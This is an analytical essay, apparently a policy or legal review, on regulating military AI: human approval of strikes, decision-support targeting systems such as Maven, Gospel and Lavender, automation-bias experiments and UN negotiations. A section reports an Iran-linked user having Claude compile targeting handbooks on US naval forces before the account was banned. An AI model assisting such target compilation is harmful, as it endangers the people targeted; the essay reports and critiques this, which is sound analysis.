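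The chair's capability test partly addresses this. A weapon that could attack without the operator's approval stays in the category even if a button is added. But the test does not cover a weapon that cannot fire until someone presses the button. It probably does not cover a separate program that recommends targets either, since the December draft covers only technology that is functionally integrated with a weapon.

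A better reply is that human control should mean more than approval. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control", and the December draft suggests what this might involve. A person should assess the legal obligations, operators should have training and understandable displays, and states should take measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. If states applied these requirements to weapons that wait for human approval, careless approval would no longer be enough. But they would then be regulating how people make decisions with AI, which goes well beyond weapons that act without a human.

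Even a hurried approval has some value, because it identifies a person who must answer for the attack and who can refuse if the picture plainly shows a school bus. How much protection this gives depends on how people review a machine's recommendations under pressure. A rule that requires only human approval would still allow a machine to find the targets, rank them and set the pace of the attacks.

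## The view that the line must also cover help with targeting

Some campaigners and lawyers think that a rule confined to autonomous weapons leaves out software that already influences who dies in a war, such as a program that ranks buildings for an officer to approve. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that software now does so much of the identifying, selecting and nominating of targets that it can crowd out the person who formally decides. They observe that people nevertheless often describe these programs as aids that do not influence the decision.

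People who hold this view would draw the line earlier in the targeting cycle, at the point where software first proposes a target. They disagree about whether armies should ever let software propose targets.

### Why approval may not be enough

Anthropic refuses to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal leaves out help with targeting, and American forces reportedly still used Claude to help pick targets in Iran. In the April 2026 article *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, Villar accepts that the refusal may have ethical value but objects that it seems to treat a human's authorization as the main safeguard. A person who must approve an attack has the power to intervene but may not know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and Villar thinks the long debate over human control has encouraged people to confuse that power with that knowledge.

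Under the law of war, a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection from attack only while taking part. An officer who sees a man lifting a crate into a truck therefore needs to know what is in the crate, who is nearby and what has just happened there. A program that recommends targets looks for features that known fighters share and passes on the people who match. The officer receives a conclusion without most of the circumstances that might justify it. Villar argues that this can damage judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does. The officer judges after the software has filtered out the facts, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge before the facts exist.

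How true this is depends on what else the officer can see. An officer who has the drone footage on the same screen and time to watch it can recover much of the context. The argument is therefore stronger against one way of using these systems than against the systems themselves, and Villar does not call for a ban. Villar also suggests that armies adopt decision-support systems to win public acceptance for machine targeting, but this is harder to believe as a main motive, because an army with more sensor data than its analysts can read has an obvious reason to buy software that sorts it.

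Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, makes a more practical case. The law assumes that attackers can foresee roughly how their methods will perform, but simulations and trials give only a partial picture of an AI system, and data from one war may be a poor guide to how it will perform in another. The briefing also warns of automation bias, particularly because the screen may not show that the data behind a recommendation are incomplete. These systems are hard to understand partly for technical reasons, but also because of secrecy, poor documentation or lack of training, which an army could fix.

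The briefing's best argument is about speed. In 2025 the British Army tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia, and presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Fewer precautions are feasible in two minutes than in two hours. Human Rights Watch replies that an army cannot choose a faster method and then use the resulting lack of time as an excuse. This fills a gap in the view that existing law is enough, because without it the duty to check targets would shrink each time the software got faster. The argument applies best to planned bombing campaigns, and less well to a crew under missile attack, which did not choose to hurry.

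### Which proposals are bans and which are duties

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a March statement for the British campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. They worry about biased data. They also worry that even systems that work require mass surveillance and the sorting of whole populations under labels that mark some people for violence. Human Rights Watch supports a similar moratorium jointly with Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 groups that it helped to found.

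| Proposal | Ban or duty | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI as a basis for choosing targets until rules exist | Temporary ban | Guyot and Moyes; Human Rights Watch |
| Never let AI be the primary basis for a life-and-death decision | Permanent ban | Guyot and Moyes |
| Keep unreliable data, or data gathered in breach of human rights, out of targeting systems | Permanent ban on certain inputs | Human Rights Watch |
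| Respect a person's refusal to have personal data used for targeting | Duty on states and companies | Guyot and Moyes |
| Make systems traceable | Duty | Both |
| Disclose how the military uses AI in targeting and what harm results | Duty | Both |
| Keep the speed and number of recommendations within what users can take in | Duty | Human Rights Watch |

Human Rights Watch would lift the temporary ban only after states had taken several steps, including requiring "explainability" in all systems. Engineers often cannot explain how a large AI model reached a particular output, so a strict reading of that condition could keep such models out of targeting indefinitely.

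The scope of the permanent ban depends on what "primary basis" means. One workable test is whether the officer would have enough evidence to attack without the AI's recommendation. Suppose a program flags a house, and an analyst then watches it for two days and sees armed couriers come and go. The analyst watched the house because the program flagged it, but the surveillance justifies the strike. If the analyst checks only that the house exists, the program's recommendation is the primary basis. The test is harder to apply when AI also produced the other evidence, such as a summary of the two days of video. The temporary halt is stricter than this test because it would also forbid the original tip.

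Traceability would let investigators work out after a strike what the software recommended and from which data. Disclosure would let outsiders know what to ask. Armies will object that publishing details helps an enemy fool the software, and for some details this is true. A state could still say it uses AI to nominate targets, and report how many civilians died in the resulting attacks, without revealing which patterns the software looks for.

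The right to refuse the use of personal data would probably have little effect on military surveillance, because armies track their enemies' phones without asking permission. It could matter more for companies such as phone networks and app makers, which hold data on millions of people who never expected it to reach a targeting system. Guyot and Moyes want companies to be obliged to protect those people. Human Rights Watch would also forbid armies to take data collected for one legitimate purpose and use it for an unrelated one.

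### Refusing military AI altogether

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since 1915, rejects all military use of AI rather than drawing a line within it. In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Acheson (2025) asks states to stop using AI for military purposes, pass national laws to that end and pursue a worldwide ban. The paper also calls for technology workers to pledge not to build military AI, and for banks and pension funds to pledge not to finance it. This position resembles the non-military reading of "peaceful purposes" in space law, and it makes a program that schedules aircraft repairs as unacceptable as one that ranks buildings as targets.

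Several of Acheson's reasons concern the use of force. Acheson argues that software feels no mercy and will not challenge an order. It can misread a scene that a person would understand from a tone of voice or a gesture, and it can amplify prejudice in its training data. Acheson also expects AI to make war more likely, as armed drones arguably did, because the side that has it risks fewer of its own soldiers. Poorer countries would then face the danger, because richer ones test and use the technology there.

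These are reasons to keep AI away from decisions about killing, but they have little to do with repairs. Some of the evidence is also dated, since Acheson cites a 2024 news report of a government trial in which AI summarized documents worse than people did, and models have improved a great deal since then.

Acheson's argument that firms and armies keep extending AI from one use to the next does support a total ban. Regulation cannot stop them, in Acheson's view, because the profits are too large. The American company Anduril, for example, began in 2017 with surveillance systems for military bases, then built towers on the Mexican border, and later won contracts for attack drones. West similarly argues that the acceptance of military satellites encouraged weapons in space. If support uses regularly lead to weapon uses, a line between them will not last. But one company's history shows only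 that the move is possible and profitable, not that buying repair software leads an army to buy targeting software. A ban on targeting software would address the danger more directly.

The submission's other general argument is that military AI harms the environment because its data centres consume electricity and water. This applies to repair programs too, but equally to civilian AI, and Acheson accepts this and asks for less use of AI overall.

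### The UN track on military AI

Acheson was responding to a request from the UN General Assembly. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, which asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The resulting report, published in June 2025, was the first by a Secretary-General on AI in the military domain, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin. It includes submissions from bodies other than governments, among them the ICRC and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

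A second resolution, 80/58, followed on 1 December 2025. According to United Nations records, 167 states voted in favour and five voted against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the resolution set up three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva and asked the office for a factual summary.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, were the first UN meeting of their kind and that the United States did not attend. Participants discussed a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which is close to what Human Rights Watch wants. They also discussed milder steps, such as sharing information or pledging voluntarily to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants reached no consensus on measures but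 largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a third resolution with 171 states in support. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Uyen Nguyen, 2026). Though still a dialogue, this sounds more regular than a single round of exchanges.

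Outside the UN, governments meet at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a "Call to Action", and the second, in Seoul in 2024, a "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls binding rules "still a pipe dream". Human Rights Watch complains that the discussion of "responsibility" at these meetings is so abstract that it may obscure duties states already have under international law.

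In October 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced another forum, where governments, companies and researchers can meet, along with voluntary guidelines for industry. All five major nuclear powers have funded the centre that runs the forum, including the United States and Russia, which voted against the Assembly's resolution. Robin Geiss, the institute's director, told reporters that AI was spreading into early warning, reconnaissance and other work, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (quoted in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)).

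Geiss's remark helps explain why the track on military AI is broader than the talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks concern one kind of weapon, for which diplomats have at least a working definition. The military AI track includes nearly everything else, from training and repairs to targeting and nuclear command. No single rule could sensibly cover all of that, so governments tend to agree on general principles. Human Rights Watch asks them to start with the uses that most endanger civilians.

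It is also softer because it has no mandate to write rules, while the expert group on autonomous weapons has to produce an instrument, binding or not. Resolution 79/239 asked about the opportunities of military AI as well as the challenges, and many of the states taking part already use the software or want to buy it. Guyot and Moyes call the discussions so far "broadly permissive" and fear that they will legitimize what armies are already doing.

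The mild wording of the 2026 resolution on military AI probably attracted votes. It won 171. According to Stop Killer Robots, the First Committee's firmer resolution on autonomous weapons won 156 in November 2025. The Assembly can be more specific on narrow subjects. In 2025 it demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, although Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia voted against this too.

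Navigation satellites didn't fit clearly into either of the UN's two tracks on space, and neither track made rules for them. Targeting software has a track, but it has produced almost no rules so far. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but that this would probably be difficult because there are so many competing initiatives and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

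### Could a ban cost civilian lives?

Some governments say decision-support systems can protect civilians. Software might identify a building on the target list as a clinic, or estimate a blast's reach more accurately. If they are right, a moratorium could lead to civilian deaths that the software would have prevented.

Guyot and Moyes reply that "imagined benefits" in hypothetical cases should not outweigh harm in real wars, where the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. This fairly answers anyone who defends current practice by pointing to what the software might do one day. It does not fully answer the general objection, because a few campaigns cannot show what a more careful army would do with the same tools. Such an army could use the time it saved to check each target more thoroughly. Whether armies do this is an empirical question, but Britain has promoted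 ASGARD as a way of doubling its army's lethality, which suggests that at least some intend to use the tools differently.

A narrower rule that forbids software to nominate targets but allows it to warn against attacking them would avoid part of the dispute. An alert that a school lies within the blast area gives the officer a reason to stop. If the alert is false, the army loses a target, but the error does not directly kill civilians. But officers may treat the lack of a warning as permission. If the program usually warns about schools and this time does not, a hurried officer may stop looking for one. Human Rights Watch makes a related point about software that understates the expected harm to civilians. A low estimate can help to justify an attack, so the rule would have to treat estimates as recommendations when officers use them to clear a strike.

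### Would it cover every database and map?

The other common objection is that nearly all military information helps with targeting. An officer may use a paper map, a search of old reports or a spreadsheet sorted by date to find an enemy headquarters. A rule against "help with targeting" that covered all of these would be absurd, and armies would ignore it.

Villar replies that the rule should cover only systems that generate target profiles themselves, turning scattered data into a list of things ready for attack. A system that only displays what an army has gathered leaves the officer to decide which people or objects are lawful targets. On this test, a map of every building in a district is acceptable, and so is a search for reports that mention a street, but the ranked list of buildings is not.

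Some cases fall in between. An officer might ask a database for every house where the phones of three known commanders were present on the same night. The software produces a list of possible targets, but a person chose the rule and can explain it. Villar contrasts older programs, whose rules people wrote, with machine learning, in which the system finds its own. A line that covered only machine learning would exclude the officer's search, but it would also miss some dangerous systems whose rules people wrote, such as one that treats every man of military age as a suspect. Human Rights Watch studied four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, some of which may not have used AI, and found that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations. Its moratorium covers only AI, although many of its reasons apply to simpler software.

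Displays can also mislead. A video summary that mentions the armed men in a courtyard but leaves out the children influences the targeting decision without recommending anything. A duty to keep the original video and let officers check it would help more here than a ban on recommendations.

General-purpose language models make the boundary harder to enforce, because a user can cross it by asking one more question. An officer can ask a model to summarize reports about twelve buildings, then ask which one to hit first. The product is the same for both requests, so classifying it as a display tool when the army bought it would not prevent the second. A workable rule would have to forbid the question or require that the model be blocked from answering it, and checking compliance would require a record of the exchange.

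## Does a system that recommends targets remain a support tool?

A program that ranks buildings for attack deals with particular targets, unlike a GPS satellite. It is the first case on which the main views disagree, mostly over how much weight to give an officer's approval of each strike.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens in practice, particularly whether reviewers can recognize bad recommendations and do reject them. Armies have used such programs in several wars, so there is some evidence, but many of the most useful figures come from anonymous soldiers or from officials who were promoting the software.

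### How support can turn into selection

The user of a decision-support system chooses each target, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that the system affects that choice by determining what the user looks at. It is also designed to give a simplified picture of the battlefield, which can mislead the user even when the software works as intended.

Speed adds to the problem because a force that attacks in quick succession may strike before better information arrives, for example before anyone notices that a family has moved into the targeted building. Blanchard and Bruun argue that speed combined with automation bias can turn decision-support systems into "de facto AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). In such cases the operator still approves every attack, but passively, so the software in effect selects the targets.

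Whether this happens depends partly on the equipment around the software. In some experimental programmes, the recommending system connects to fire control and can automatically cue a weapon for the user. This leaves fewer steps between a recommendation and a shot, and fewer chances for a colleague to object. It also depends on who may authorize a strike and what they must check first. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of Israel's Gospel, where people formally authorize each strike but the process is reportedly built to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

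On this account, the same software could be a support tool in one headquarters and effectively select the targets in another. That is plausible, but it makes a rule awkward to write, because classifying the software would mean looking at how each headquarters uses it.

### Maven before the Iran war

The American system, Maven, has the longest record. It has two main parts. One is a set of vision algorithms that contractors trained on drone video and other images to detect vehicles, people and buildings. The other is Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports in a single display. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates Maven's first use to December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, drawing on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

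In 2019, a detection by Maven's software led to an attack during an American special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound, but the software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

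As far as Barakat's account goes, Maven detected a vehicle but made no recommendation. This is a minimal form of support, and a person decided that the vehicle was a threat. If the account is right, the commander made the fatal mistake but would not have made it without the detection.

Shabibi also looked at Somalia and found no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm to civilians. The article's headline makes a stronger claim, linking the introduction of AI to increased harm. That link is hard to establish because the number of Maven-assisted strikes is still secret. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, which alone could have increased the harm.

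In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (which runs American operations in the Middle East), said that computer vision had helped to identify more than 85 targets that American aircraft had hit in Iraq and Syria. This was the first public confirmation that Maven had helped to find the targets of specific strikes. The military later accepted that the strikes had unintentionally killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike hit it.

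Airwars asked Central Command whether AI had caused the mistake. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI at any point in choosing the target, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The two answers seem inconsistent. If the second is right, the military could not tell which of its strikes in a single night had relied on Maven, so it could not have learned from them whether Maven made strikes safer.

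Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven's vision algorithms, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting the targets it dismissed. He also said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg, using Maven and Palantir's software, had outperformed the targeting cell of about 2,000 people that worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He did not say that the 20 people checked all 1,000 decisions. If they did, and shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

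The figures for accuracy are less impressive, though they are older. Ukraine received a basic version of Maven after Russia's invasion in 2022, to help it find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars reports mixed results. Snow, thick foliage and decoys confused the algorithms, and in desert like that of western Iraq their accuracy could fall below 30%. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the American corps behind the February strikes could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the software in use today. They do show that the US military was using Maven to find targets when its own soldiers were better at recognizing a tank.

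### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Some of what is known about Israeli systems such as Gospel (for structures) and Lavender (for people) comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. He added that the military had attacked about half of them. Officers may have examined and rejected the rest, or the fighting, which lasted eleven days, may have ended before the military could attack them.

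The evidence on Lavender is weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous testimony. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the military had approved the list for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said the check on each target often consisted of confirming that the target was a man.

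The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts directly contradict each other on how people used the software. The military did not publish review times or rejection rates, which could have shown that the officers were wrong. The similar accounts from six sources deserve some weight, but outsiders can't check whom they worked with or how typical their experience was.

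If the officers' figures are right, a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths.

The officers' account also casts doubt on the idea that there were too many targets to review. One person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 26 eight-hour days. The officer who gave the 20-second figure reported doing "dozens" a day, and even ninety would take only half an hour. The officer surely had other work, but an army that wanted ten minutes of review for each name could probably have found the staff. The short reviews, if they happened, look more like a policy than an unavoidable result of the software's speed.

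### The Iran campaign and the school in Minab

This kind of targeting was used on a larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The two countries hit 13,000 targets within a month with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, Brian Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react.

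Maven may have "supported" a strike by nominating the target, matching it to a weapon, or merely displaying a target that analysts had chosen years earlier. A strike in which staff used it only as a map is not evidence for or against automation bias. The count of strikes therefore shows how heavily the American military has come to depend on the system, but not how often the system chose the target.

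The military also had fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. These staff did not necessarily approve each target, but their work was one way someone might have noticed that a target was wrong.

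On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Early reports gave a death toll of at least 175, while O'Connor's November article gives 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. The evidence that the United States was responsible is stronger than the evidence that the strike was an AI mistake, as many people have described it.

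A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the strike, according to two American officials who spoke to The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). A New York Times article that ran in Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), reported that the school stood beside an Iranian base and that its building had once been part of the base. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. These details come from officials describing unfinished findings, so they are better founded than rumour but are not an official account.

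Three people, also anonymous, told CNN that the military's target-development platform had displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is true, officials overrode a correct warning from the software, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias.

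Nobody has established publicly that an AI system nominated the school or classified it as a military building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the internal inquiry denied that the technology caused the misidentification and attributed it to "human error". The blog objects that human error is hard to separate from software that determines how officers receive and process intelligence.

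The most careful critics of AI accept that it may not have produced the bad data. According to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at great speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This fits the reported alerts, since officials who skip a check for expediency are presumably in a hurry. But old data has also led to terrible mistakes when operations moved more slowly. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps. To show that AI mattered in Minab, an investigator would need to know whether staff would have rechecked the school's entry if the campaign had had fewer targets.

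The Pentagon could answer much of this. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school site. More than 120 days later there was still no final accounting, and as of late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

### What experiments show about people who review a machine

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that flagged important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The experiment is old and the aid was simple, but the result bears directly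 on the worry that officers will treat the lack of a warning as permission.

A more recent experiment, reported in Colin Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), is much closer to targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, said which it was, and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, though the participants did not know this. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it, no better than chance.

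This effect is large, but the experiment's design favoured it. The images had disappeared, so participants had only a weak memory to weigh against a confident adviser's opinion, and deferring was not obviously unreasonable. They were also not trained analysts, who can usually replay the footage. The experiment is therefore a fairly good model of an officer deciding in 20 seconds from a summary, but a poor one when the officer has an hour and the original video.

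Training may reduce automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military setting, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This is mildly encouraging for armies that teach their staff how the software fails, but worrying for any that issue it widely after a short course. Maven's user base more than quadrupled in about a year after the 2024 strikes, according to Airwars.

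Both studies date from 2024, before the current generation of models. Better software could make the bias stronger, since people who have seen a system be right hundreds of times have good reason to expect it to be right again. Neither study tested the most important situation, in which targeting staff work through a long queue.

### An illustration: ten times the targets, the same reviewers

The more targets a program recommends, the less time officers have to review each one. Suppose it recommends 100 targets a day, 10 of them wrong, and five officers split the reviews over an eight-hour day. They have 24 minutes for each target. If they catch half of the errors and never reject a correct target, they approve 95 targets, of which 5 are wrong.

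Now the program recommends 1,000 targets a day, 100 of them wrong. The army adds no reviewers, so the officers have 2.4 minutes for each target. The outcome depends on how they respond.

| Recommendations a day | What the officers do | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Review all of them carefully | 5 | 5 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | Review all of them quickly, and somehow still catch half the errors | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
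| 1,000 | Review 100 carefully and approve the rest | 5 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Review 100 carefully and hold the rest back | 5 | 5 | 5.3% |

Even if the officers catch errors just as well when they hurry, the number of wrong targets they approve rises tenfold, from 5 to 50. If they approve most of the list without checking it, the number rises to 95. It also rises to 95 if they check every target but their chance of catching an error falls in proportion to the time they have, from 50% to 5%.

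At that point, 9.5% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10% of the program's original list. The review has changed almost nothing, so the officers are no longer, in any useful sense, deciding which targets to attack, although each approval has a name on it. It is reasonable to say that approval stops being a decision when review leaves the list nearly unchanged, even though the reviewers could have found errors in it with more time.

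The officers can avoid this by holding back any targets they have no time to check. The army then attacks no more targets than before and loses most of the speed it bought the software to gain. A commander who wants to strike faster will not like that, and the resulting pressure on the officers seems a more serious threat to human control than any individual's trust in machines. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them.

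Supporters of the software can reasonably reply that the program might also be more accurate than the analysts it replaces. Suppose only 10 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If the officers check 100 carefully and approve the rest, they will on average approve between 9 and 10 wrong targets a day. That is nearly twice as many as the 5 in the slow case, but they make up less than 1% of the attacks, compared with 5.3%. Each strike is therefore much less likely to hit the wrong place, even though the officers still approve most targets without checking them carefully.

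The total number of mistaken strikes matters more to civilians than the percentage, and even with a better target list, the total rises unless the army makes fewer attacks. The numbers from Iran suggest that armies do not reduce their attacks when they have many targets to hit.

### What records would settle it

Three kinds of record would show whether a system like Maven remains a support tool in a particular headquarters, and each is misleading without the others. The most obvious is a record of how long an officer spends on each recommendation and what the officer opens while reviewing it. Twenty seconds is too little to judge whether a stranger is a fighter, but it might be enough to confirm a missile launcher that three analysts have been watching all week. A long review may only mean that the officer left the screen open.

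Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because if officers reject 1 target in 200, the program could be excellent or the officers could be barely checking. An army could find out which by planting false recommendations in the queue, well before any weapon is involved, and counting how many the officers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting fake weapon images into X-ray pictures. The test would directly measure the catch rate in the illustration for actual staff working at their normal speed, and the army could publish the result without revealing to an enemy how the program finds targets.

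The rate of errors found after strikes matters most, because it shows whether review is protecting anyone. The present record is also worst here. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine what technology had helped select the target. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is not whether a person or a machine decides but "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". That understates the importance of the decision, since a later check cannot protect the people the strike hit. But Lewis is right that without such checks an army cannot tell whether its tools are making strikes better or worse.

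None of this requires new technology. A targeting platform that can display an alert about old intelligence can presumably record who dismissed the alert and how quickly. Whitworth has said that the agency behind Maven's algorithms uses AI so routinely that it created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the military included that label in the file on each strike, Central Command could at least say whether AI had helped choose the car beside Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

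## Where intelligence, logistics and cyber uses fall

Maven is now more than a targeting system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that it was taking on logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). It had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. An officer may soon be able to check a stock of shells and nominate a building for attack in the same program, so a rule that put all of Maven in one category would misclassify one of those tasks. The rule therefore has to classify uses rather than whole systems, and most military uses of AI other than recommending targets are intelligence, logistics or cyber work.

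### Intelligence

Suppose a program examines satellite photographs of a missile base and finds eleven mobile launchers. An arms-control office can compare that number with a treaty limit. A warning centre can raise the alarm if several launchers leave their garages overnight. An air force can use the launchers' positions to bomb them. The program does the same work in all three cases. It finds the launchers, marks their positions and records when the satellite took the picture.

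A treaty monitor needs a reliable total of launchers, which can be weeks old and need not include coordinates, while a strike planner has to know where each launcher is now. A government could therefore build a monitoring system that releases only delayed totals, which would be of little use for planning strikes. This approach fails for early warning, because a warning that arrives a day late is worthless.

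Armed forces mostly want to shorten the delay. Stanley said that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now see them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress in May about a simpler use. During the Iran war, his troops used AI "bots" to turn top secret intelligence into a secret-level version in seconds, which made it easier to share with drone operators on the ground, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

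Using AI to lower a document's classification is clerical work, and hardly anyone proposes to restrict it. But when drone operators will read the document, it may be one of the last steps before an attack. If the AI removed a note that the source was unreliable, the operators would have no way of knowing.

### The Iran-linked targeting handbooks

A civilian chatbot can do this kind of analysis too. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) described an Iran-linked user who had Claude collect and analyse public information to recommend targets among US naval forces in the region. The user gathered the names of American personnel from photo captions, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. This produced what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". The user also had Claude compile research on known flaws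 in shipboard equipment. Anthropic banned the account and shared its findings with governments. It did not name the user or report that any attack had followed.

*Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* (Schuler, 2026) points out that much of the information was already public and that Claude helped automate its collection, analysis and packaging. Experts concluded that, in the words of a 2026 CBS News headline, *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. The case shows that AI made the handbooks easier to compile, but not that they were accurate or that anyone able to fire a missile read them.

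*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude in the same war for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

Anthropic had no objection to American intelligence analysis but banned the Iran-linked user. Claude reportedly helped both sides identify things to attack, so Anthropic was drawing the line by user rather than by what the software did. That is unsurprising for an American company, but Iran has no reason to accept it as a general rule. The law of war doesn't favour either side here, since each side's warships are lawful targets for the other in an armed conflict. People who think existing law is enough can oppose the handbooks because they oppose Iran, but not because a model wrote them. Anyone who wants to stop software from nominating targets would have to object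 to both uses.

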